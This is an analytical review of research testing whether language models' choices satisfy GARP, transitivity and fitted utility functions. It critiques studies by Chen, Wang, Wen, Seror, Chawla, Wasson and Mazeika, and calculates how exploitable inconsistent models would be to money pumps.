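In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring an experiment's power to detect irrational choices by simulating agents that choose at random and counting how many violate GARP. More rounds greatly increase this power, since 25 rounds contain 300 pairs of choices that could conflict. When Chen and colleagues ran this check on their 25 budgets, 99.9% of the simulated agents violated GARP.

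The check rules out random choice as an explanation for a pass. It doesn't rule out simple rules, which matter more for language models.

### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their prompt told it to act as a human decision maker and choose the solutions it liked most. In each task it divided 100 points between two commodities, at prices stated in the form "1 point = X units". The commodities differed across four domains:

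- risk: two assets with uncertain payoffs
- time: a payment today and a payment in a month
- social: a payment to itself and a payment to a stranger
- food: meat and tomatoes

Each domain had 25 tasks, and the researchers repeated each set 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in all. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample for a parallel experiment.

GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 repetitions, depending on the domain, and its average CCEI was higher than people's in all four domains. It also responded more reliably to prices than people did. The correlation between a good's relative price and the relative quantity the model bought was between −0.95 and −0.99, where −1 means that it always bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. For people, the averages ranged from −0.67 to −0.83.

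Two changes to the task undid much of this. In one, the researchers kept every budget the same but wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit", so that "1 point = 0.5 units" would become "2 points = 1 unit". In the other, they listed 11 options on the budget line and asked the model to pick one.

| Mean CCEI | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, restated prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
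| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Both changes also reduced people's consistency, but by a smaller amount. With restated prices, the model's purchases had almost no relation to prices in the risk and time domains. In the social domain, it tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive. Raising the temperature or telling the model that it had a demographic trait, such as being elderly or a woman, made no difference to its CCEI.

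Chen and colleagues suggest that the model relied on common phrases. "50-50 split" is frequent in texts about dividing things, which might lead the model to choose the midpoint when the price format is unfamiliar. "All or nothing" might lead it to choose the first or last item in a list. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always chose the midpoint of its budget line would satisfy GARP perfectly, and so would one that always spent everything on the same good. To score 0.698, the model must have switched between ways of answering.

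### Larger and smaller models in 2025

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models, two large (OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) and two small (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters). Each model again made 25 decisions per set, with 100 sets in each condition. In the standard version, the model answered one question at a time, with the earlier conversation in its context. One variation put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and another replaced the free answer with a list of 21 options.

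| Mean CCEI (risk / social) | Standard | All 25 at once | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

Wang and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence from budget tasks that inconsistency declines with capability. Listing the options had lowered GPT-3.5's CCEI by 0.09 to 0.22, but it had no significant effect on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, though it still made the two small models less consistent. The comparison covers only four models from four developers, and the reported variations don't include restated prices, which had produced GPT-3.5's lowest score. It is therefore still unknown whether larger models are also consistent when prices are restated.

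The small models' pattern seems to reflect difficulty with the task more than unstable preferences, though the GARP test can't distinguish the two. Llama's preferences about sharing money with a stranger presumably don't depend on whether the questions are asked together. But keeping track of 25 budgets in one reply is harder than handling one at a time, and a model that makes more mistakes will contradict itself more often.

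*PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing AI agents, lists results for other models, including GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.3, which both received a perfect CCEI of 1.0 in a 25-round investment game. But these scores are hard to interpret because the formula, as the project describes it, treats the stated return on each point invested in an asset as that asset's price. A higher return makes an asset a better deal, so the formula counts better deals as more expensive.

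Suppose two assets return 0.8 and 0.5 in one round and 0.5 and 0.8 in the next. An investor who sensibly puts all 100 points into the better asset each time would, under this formula, spend 80 in each round and reject the other round's bundle, which cost 50, for a CCEI of about 0.63. An investor who ignored the returns and always split the points evenly would score a perfect 1.0. The project's results therefore can't show whether GPT-4.5 chose more consistently than its predecessors.

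### Professional roles

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a much larger effect from a much smaller change. Wen tested OpenAI's o1-mini on budget tasks modelled on those of Chen and colleagues, instructing it to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no speciality.

| Subjects | GARP violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
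| Basic agent, listed as "new" | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation conflicts with economic rationality. The violation counts don't support this, because the basic agent has more violations than the biotechnology expert in one of its two listings. The conclusion therefore depends on the CCEI, but the experts' scores are low enough to raise doubts about the data. An agent would score 0.125, for instance, if it bought only the first good at prices (8,1) and only the second at (1,8), each time choosing the good that cost eight times as much. Being an economist doesn't explain why a model would do that. Wen also lists a CCEI of 0.873 for GPT-3.5, citing Chen and colleagues, but their baseline averages were all at least 0.997.

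Wang and colleagues found nothing similar. They assigned their four models various genders, ages, education levels, ethnicities and occupations, and compared each model's CCEI with and without the role. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant difference. They didn't test o1-mini, so it could be an exception, but an error in how Wen recorded or scored the choices seems more likely.

### Moral choices as budgets

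Budget tasks can involve moral judgments instead of goods. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five moral statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society.

To create trade-offs, Seror put a price on the answers. In a typical round, a point of agreement cost two units for one statement and one unit for each of the others, and the five answers together had to cost exactly 12 units. Agreeing more with one statement therefore meant agreeing less with others. In other rounds, some scales were reversed, so disagreement cost units. There were 160 such rounds. Because the models made arithmetic errors when constructing valid answers themselves, each round offered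 100 ready-made sets of answers in random order.

Seror compared the models with 1,000 simulated agents that picked at random from the same menus. The models didn't have to pass GARP outright, because a menu of 100 might omit the answers that a perfectly consistent model would choose. Two models (versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet) had a higher CCEI than 99% of the random agents. Five more beat 95%, and another two beat 90%.

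If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have beaten 95% of random choosers by luck. Seven did, so at least some of the models were probably responding to the content. But the test could not distinguish 30 of the models from random choosers, even at the 90% level. Some of these answered "Option 1" round after round, and one added that its choice was "just a random selection". Greater capability didn't clearly help. One of the seven was Llama 3.2-1B, a tiny model that had answered 0 to every question when it could give any answer.

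Even those seven were much less consistent than GPT-3.5 was with meat and tomatoes. The lowest CCEI among them was 0.333, although Seror warns that the restricted menus lower the scores. Seror also estimated each model's ideal answers, and those of the seven all lay between about 2.2 and 3.1, close to the middle of the scale. A model with no view on any of the five statements would produce the same pattern, and also pass, if it picked the option closest to neutral on every question.

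All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a budget study of the leading models released since then. The only GARP tests of language models in Andrews's August 2026 review of the evidence were those of Chen and colleagues, Wen, and Seror.

### Rules that pass perfectly

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and always spends half of it on each good. At prices (1,2) it buys (50,25), and at (2,1) it buys (25,50). This agent can't violate GARP at any prices, because it behaves exactly as if it were maximising the product of the two quantities. If it spends *a* on the first good and 100 − *a* on the second, that product is *a*(100 − *a*) divided by both prices, which is largest when *a* is 50, whatever the prices are.

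The rule earns a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index of 0. It also scores perfectly on response to prices, with a correlation of −1, since spending a fixed amount on a good means buying less of it when it costs more. Bronars's check doesn't flag the agent, because it isn't choosing at random. Even Lanier and colleagues' arbitrageur makes no profit from it when the budget is the same in every round. Yet the agent could follow the rule without having any opinion about the goods or even knowing what they are.

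GPT-3.5 behaved slightly differently. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to its baseline choices imply that when one good cost twice as much as the other, the model put about two-thirds of its points into the cheaper one. Another mechanical rule, dividing the points in proportion to how many units each point buys, gives the same split. That rule also passes GARP perfectly, since it maximises the sum of the square roots of the two quantities. In the fitted functions, it corresponds to a weight of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.5, and the estimates for GPT-3.5 were 0.50 to 0.51 for the weight and 0.47 to 0.52 for the curvature.

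GPT-3.5 treated meat and tomatoes much like money now and money later. People's curvature estimates varied more across domains, from 0.33 in the social domain to 0.98 in the time domain, as one might expect when the choices are about such different things. The similarity in GPT-3.5's choices suggests that the numbers in the prompt mattered far more than the goods, though it doesn't prove that the model was following the proportional rule.

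Larger models also tend to choose even splits. In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o consistently gave away half of its $100 when asked to share it with another player. DeepSeek-V3 consistently contributed half its money to a common pool. It also opened 50 boxes in a gamble about how many of 100 to open.

Passing the GARP test therefore proves only that some utility function fits the agent's choices in the rounds it faced. This is still useful evidence about exploitability, because an agent that follows a mechanical rule is just as hard to money-pump in those rounds as one that cares about the goods. But a rule about numbers or positions may depend on how the question is presented, which an adversary can change.

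Suppose a model always picks the first option in a list that runs from "everything on the first good" to "everything on the second". It spends all its money on the first good every time, which satisfies GARP. If the list is reversed, it spends everything on the second good and again satisfies GARP. But someone who controls the order can have it buy 50 units of the first good at prices (2,1) and 50 units of the second at (1,2). Each purchase costs 100, and each bundle would have cost only 50 at the other round's prices. The combined choices have a CCEI of 0.5, although a test using either order alone would have given a score of 1.

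## Cycles in pairwise choices

A researcher can test transitivity without prices or budgets by asking a model to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, then checking whether some ranking fits all three answers. Of the eight possible sets of answers, six fit a ranking and two are cycles. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would therefore produce cycles in a quarter of triads (groups of three options) on average.

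Most language models do better than that. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested models as judges of long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama 4's 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's 15.3%. Cycles were rarer still in the portfolio choices tested in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), where transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues conclude from earlier studies of models as judges that cycles are common and that weaker models produce more of them.

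*Testing Transitivity* explains that human subjects' apparent violations of transitivity can come from random error, from preferences that change between questions, or from preferences that really are cyclic. Counting cycles doesn't distinguish these causes, but the difference matters to an exploiter, because the dean's scheme relies on the candidate wanting the same things at every offer. To tell the causes apart, researchers ask about each pair many times and test the choice frequencies.

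### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that it also choose A over C at least half the time, which rules out cycles in its majority choices. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that it choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B, and at least as often as it chooses B over C.

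If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the majority choices give the ranking A, B, C. There is no majority cycle, so the weak condition holds. The strong condition fails by 30 percentage points because it requires A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

The strong condition follows from the simplest explanation of varying answers, the random utility model. Each option has a fixed score, and whenever the language model answers, it adds fresh random noise to each score and chooses the option with the higher total. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A has the highest score and C the lowest. The gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps, so noise should reverse that choice no more often than the others. This assumes that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. If so, a failure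 of the strong condition rules out fixed scores with added noise, even when the majority choices are transitive.

### Three voters in one model

A model's answers can also vary because it has several rankings and switches between them. Its choices can then form a cycle even if none of the rankings does, just as majority votes can form a cycle when no voter's preferences do. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model has the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. If the model picked one ranking at random for each question, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, and so would fail even the weak condition.

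Yet a mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If each of the first two comparisons holds 90% of the time, both must hold together at least 80% of the time, so A must beat C at least 80% of the time. In general, the frequency of A over B plus that of B over C, minus that of A over C, can't exceed 1. Frequencies of 90%, 90% and 60% give 1.2, so no mixture of rankings fits them. The three voters' rankings give exactly 1, the most a mixture allows.

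| A over B / B over C / A over C | Weak condition | Strong condition | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% / 90% | holds | holds | yes |
| 70% / 70% / 60% | holds | fails by 0.10 | yes |
| 90% / 90% / 60% | holds | fails by 0.30 | no |
| 67% / 67% / 33% (three voters) | fails | fails | yes, just |

A model can therefore pass the weak test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse. (Some economists also call a mixture of rankings a random utility model, but here the term means one fixed score per option plus noise.)

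### Ten Llama models choosing gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on both the weak and mixture conditions. It used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the probability rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step.

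The psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles like these in 1969 to produce cycles. Someone might ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but take the likelier prize when comparing the first and last gambles. The sweet-toothed coffee drinker forms a cycle in the same way. Tversky reported that some people's choices did form cycles, but Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined the data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence that any individual's preferences were intransitive.

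Song and colleagues wrote each gamble in six formats, giving the probability as a fraction or a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign, the word "dollars" or neither. They asked about every pair in both orders with ten random seeds, which gave 20 answers per pair in each format and 60,000 in all. Each answer was a single token, and the models had no memory of earlier questions.

The researchers calculated 600 Bayes factors, one for each of the two conditions in every combination of model, gamble set and format. Each Bayes factor compares how well the data support choice frequencies that meet the condition with how well they support unrestricted frequencies. The researchers treated a value above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity and a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it.

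Only 11 of the 600 results counted against transitivity, ten for the mixture condition and one for the weak condition. Seven of the 11 came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six came from the format that combined a dollar sign with a percentage. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions, and none came from the base versions.

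Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training made answers more variable. Alternatively, the base models may have passed because they had no clear preferences. A model that always chose the first gamble, or answered at random, would split evenly on every pair once the researchers combined the two orders. Such a split meets both the weak condition and the mixture condition, even though, with five options, only 12% of all possible patterns of choice frequencies meet the weak condition and 5% the mixture condition. The base models' results are therefore not good evidence that they had consistent preferences about gambles.

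### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young tested the strong condition in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven models with publicly available weights four tasks, each with 50 items and so 1,225 pairs. Two tasks had correct answers. In one, the models had to pick the US city with more people, and in the other, the isotope with the longer half-life. The other two tasks were matters of judgment, in which the models had to pick the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public.

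The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, using four wordings and labeling the items with randomly chosen letters. They then ranked the items by overall win rate and averaged the shortfall from the strong condition across all triads, counting triads that met the condition as zero.

Some shortfall would appear even if a random utility model were correct, because a limited sample gives only a rough estimate of each frequency. To find out how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts one item's chance of beating another from the difference between their overall win rates, requiring only that a larger difference never reduce that chance. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared their shortfalls with the real one. For nearly every model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than noise around a single ranking would produce.

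In one triad, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Pooling answers across wordings or orders could create such a cycle, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess shortfall remained in all eight for every model and task they reported.

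Two model families in the study include both an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one, which gives a rough view of how consistency changes with capability. Each figure below is the median excess shortfall (the real shortfall minus the average simulated one) across the eight combinations.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
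| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.000 | not reported |

The newer model was more consistent in six of the seven comparisons. In the exception, Qwen's excess on moral dilemmas more than doubled. Two families are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern is what one would expect from the coherence argument if the pressure towards consistency were real and uneven.

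### How well several rankings explain the choices

Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model contains several consistent rankings, much like the three voters. This is plausible because developers train language models on text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then on feedback from many annotators. The proposed statistical model extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard random utility model in which each item has a strength, and an item with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. The extended version has up to five sets of strengths. For each answer, it draws one set at random, with fixed weights, and then chooses either according to those strengths or with equal probability for each item.

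The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of rankings. Two rankings with equal weight count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. On moral dilemmas, the estimates ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For the Moral Machine's human participants, the estimate was 2.57. Their most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives.

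A mixture has more adjustable numbers than a single ranking, so it will usually fit the same data better even if the extra rankings are meaningless. The researchers therefore divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group with a mixture fitted to the other four. The mixture matched or beat the single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

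These results support the mixture as a description of the data, but several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also had about three effective rankings of cities by population. Denver was third among the 50 cities in two of them and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. City size is a matter of fact, so the model was evidently confused about Denver. The estimate of 4.89 is close to the maximum of 5, and in simulations the method was less accurate when the true number of rankings was five. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated between items could also produce similar data.

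The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of rankings of 1.00 on moral dilemmas, half-lives and city populations, so additional rankings added nothing. Yet it violated the strong condition on all three tasks, which no single ranking with independent noise can explain. The same is true of OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where its excess shortfall was 0.077.

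### A stricter test on moral judgments

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), the mixture did worse than a single ranking. The study covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning off. Each model had to choose the morally worse of two situations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Each set contained seven situations, one for each of seven moral principles, which made 21 pairs. There were six sets, ranging from more to less severe, and the researchers presented each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the models, so there was no sampling error.

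The majority choices formed no cycle in 36 of the 60 sets. The model followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted just 13 sets, so it usually did not explain why these models' answers varied.

The count of 13 probably makes the mixture look worse than it is, because the test counts failures without measuring their size. A model that chose A over B 99.9% of the time, B over C 99.9% and A over C 99% would break the mixture rule by 0.008, even though its choices are almost entirely consistent. Chawla and colleagues instead measured how well each explanation predicted new choices, and an approximate mixture can do well on that measure.

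Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can make a model's probabilities consistent even when the separate sets are not. When they averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical. Gemini's average passed the mixture test although none of its 12 sets did. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can turn failures of the mixture test into a pass but never the reverse. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before testing the Llama models, which may have hidden some violations.

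In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two situations in each pair changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the violations of transitivity. In one set, Grok treated physical harm as the worst in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

### When a trader could profit

Choice frequencies that don't fit a mixture of rankings are open to a kind of Dutch book. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 60%, and uses these frequencies as betting odds on how it ranks the three options. It would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A ranks above B, 90 cents for one on B above C, and 40 cents for one on C above A. The tickets cost $2.20, but at most two of the three statements can be true in any ranking, so the tickets pay at most $2 and the model loses at least 20 cents. At the three voters' frequencies the tickets cost exactly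 $2, and a sure loss is impossible. Nascimento (2022) proves in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* that the sure gain from taking the other side of such bets is small if and only if the frequencies are close to some mixture of rankings.

Suppose a trader tries to run a money pump on a model. The model holds one option, and the trader repeatedly offers to exchange it for another if the model pays one cent. The trader knows the model's choice frequencies but can't predict any particular answer. Assume that the fee is too small to affect the choice, that the model answers each offer independently of earlier ones, and that the trader loses nothing when the model refuses.

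Under these assumptions, the trader can profit from noise without any cycle. A model that chooses A over B 60% of the time accepts 60% of offers to swap B for A and 40% of offers to swap A for B. A round trip takes about 4.2 offers on average (1/0.6 + 1/0.4) and costs the model two cents, or 0.48 cents per offer. If the model chooses A 99% of the time, a round trip takes about 101 offers on average and the loss falls to 0.02 cents per offer. Noise is therefore profitable mainly when the model barely distinguishes the options.

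With three options, failing the strong condition makes a model easier to exploit even if there is no majority cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The trader does best by leading the model from A to C, then to B, then back to A. The step from A to C takes 2.5 offers on average and the other two take 1.1 each, so the model loses three cents in about 4.7 offers. If the model chose A over C 90% of the time, as the strong condition requires, the first step would take ten offers and the full cycle about 12.

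| How the model chooses | Average loss per offer (cents) |
|---|---|
| One ranking, no noise | 0 |
| Two options, 99% / 1% | 0.02 |
| Three options, 90% / 90% / 90% | 0.25 |
| Two options, 60% / 40% | 0.48 |
| Three options, 90% / 90% / 60% | 0.64 |
| Three voters, new draw at each answer | 0.67 |
| Three voters, one draw kept throughout | 0 |
| Stable cycle | 1.00 |

These losses are calculated, since none of the studies above offered a model any trades. Only the stable cycle guarantees a loss within a fixed number of offers. In the noisy cases, the model might refuse every offer, and the trader's profit becomes nearly certain only if the offers continue long enough. A noisy model would avoid most of the loss by following a simple rule, such as never paying to get back something it has just traded away.

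The three voters appear twice in the table because a mixture's exploitability depends on when the model draws a ranking. If it draws one at the start of a conversation and keeps it, it will pay only for options it prefers and stop when it reaches its favourite. If it draws a new one for each answer, it can go round the cycle indefinitely. Song, Chawla, Wasson and their colleagues all asked each question separately, so their data can't show which of these a model does. Pokharel and colleagues similarly point out that a method that draws a random ranking for each run is consistent within each run but gives different results each time, while another method could repeat the same cycle in every run.

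After a complete round trip of paid trades, a model with changing rankings has the option it started with and less money, which is worse by every one of its rankings. Without a round trip, it may be unclear whether the model has lost anything, since it paid each time for an option it ranked higher at that moment. Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, argues that models of choice based on random preferences, unlike those based on random errors, can't be used to judge coherently what is better for the chooser.

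The size of the fee also matters, and how much a model would pay can't be inferred from choice frequencies alone. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate what a person would pay for individual flights, apartments and hotels, and what payment would make that person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. That payment should equal the difference between the two items' values, but the discrepancies were large and persistent.

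Suppose a model acting for a customer values flight A at $300 and flight B at $250, but would pay $80 to swap B for A. If the customer starts with B, a trader could sell the model the swap for $80, buy A back for $300 and sell it B for $250. The customer would have flight B again and $30 less. This assumes the model would both buy and sell at its stated values.

A trader who controls the order of the options may not have to rely on chance, as with the lists in budget tasks. If a model tends to choose the first option listed, the trader could always list the new option first, swap A for B and then B for A, and collect a fee each time.

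## Utility functions fitted to models' choices

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices tests how well a single function describes all of them together, whereas counting cycles only shows where they conflict. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models and found that the fit was better for more capable models, as the coherence argument predicts. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) challenged this result with a finer test, which even the best models often failed.

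### How the fitting works

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some concern the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%") and others the model itself ("You receive a kayak"). The prompt showed the model two outcomes and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 1, 10 times in each order.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only 8,965 of them. They fitted a first set of utilities to choices between random pairs, then added pairs of outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and whose estimated utilities were close, refitting after each round. This method needs fewer comparisons because comparing a kayak with a horse gives more information about where the kayak ranks than comparing it with an asteroid strike.

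The fitted function is Thurstonian, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ². Whenever the model compares two outcomes, it behaves as if it drew a utility for each from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and chose the higher. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0 and a horse a mean of 1, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.5. The fraction is 1.41, so the model should choose the horse 92% of the time. Fitting means adjusting all 1,000 numbers until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones.

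Because each outcome has its own variance, the utility function can produce choice patterns that a ranking with equal noise cannot. Suppose an apartment has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. It beats the horse 55% of the time but beats the kayak only 78% of the time, which is less often than the horse beats the kayak. These frequencies violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though they all come from one utility function.

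This weakens one criticism of the method. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, the study of jokes, dilemmas, cities and isotopes, lists Thurstonian functions among the single-ranking explanations that its test rules out. But the test assumes equal noise for every item, so a Thurstonian function with a separate variance for each item could explain some of the violations it finds. Such a function could not explain a true majority cycle, in which A is usually chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

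### What improved with capability

To test each function, Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs and checked whether the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and ran the same analysis on simulated coin flips for comparison.

| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU score across models |
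|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Average share of answers for the favoured option | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Triads that form a cycle | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 |

Coin flips score more than 50% on the second measure because 20 flips rarely split evenly. The cycle rates are converted from logarithms, but the correlation uses the logarithms themselves. Random choices should produce cycles in 25% of triads, so the researchers' way of counting probably differs slightly from the usual one. Mazeika and colleagues write that the cycle rate fell below 1% for the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o is above 1%.

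The researchers also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87. They also tested cases where the model had to judge the odds itself, for example by comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by individual candidates. In these cases the correlation was −0.68.

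An agent could satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still do badly on this test, because the fitted utilities depend on how reliably it chooses one option over another, not on its attitude to risk. For example, it might be indifferent between a horse and an even chance of a kayak or an apartment, which puts the horse's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility exactly halfway between the other two. If its choices between the horse and the kayak often varied, but its choices between the horse and the apartment never did, the fitted utilities would put the horse much closer to the kayak. The shrinking gap is therefore evidence that two separate measures of how strongly a model prefers things come to agree, which the axioms don't require.

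The functions also had some success predicting answers to open-ended questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked, for example, which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it named the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The utilities from the different versions remained strongly correlated.

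### How much detail a good fit captures

A utility function could reach 92% accuracy even if the agent had only a rough ranking of the outcomes. Suppose an agent sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to wonderful. It always chooses the outcome from the better group, and it chooses at random between outcomes in the same group. About one random pair in six falls within a single group. A utility function would predict half of those choices by luck and all the others correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 92%.

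This agent would also seem highly transitive. It can form a cycle only when all three outcomes come from the same group, which happens in 2.7% of triads. A quarter of those will be cycles, or about 0.7% of all triads. GPT-4o may well make finer distinctions than this agent does, but its accuracy and cycle rate don't prove it. Neither do the high correlations between differently worded versions, since a stable division into six groups would also produce them.

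The lack of fine detail matters for the study's most striking results, the exchange rates between lives. The researchers fitted a curve, U = a × ln(N) + b, to the utilities of outcomes involving N people from a given country, then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although models may deny such preferences when asked directly.

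Small errors in utility have large effects on exchange rates. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*). With a slope of 0.3, a difference of 0.7 in *b* gives a rate of about ten to one, though 0.7 is small compared with the full range of outcome utilities, which is roughly −3 to 3. An exchange rate of ten can therefore come from a fairly modest difference in how often the model chose each country.

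The choices given to the models were also somewhat ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that each outcome is a piece of news about a world that the prompt otherwise leaves unspecified. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may therefore give a low utility to the news that it has been cured. The researchers report that this caused little distortion in practice.

### Indifference or a preference gap

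When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. The researchers interpret answering with a fixed letter as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow the model to do so directly, rather than as evidence that it has no real preference. Averaging the two orders, which counts such answers as a 50% preference for each option, made the fitted functions considerably better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

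The improvement suggests that order matters most when two outcomes have similar utilities. It doesn't distinguish indifference from a preference gap. Telling them apart would take a test like adding a cent to the apple. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, it has a preference gap. The published example includes no amounts between $3,000 and $10,000.

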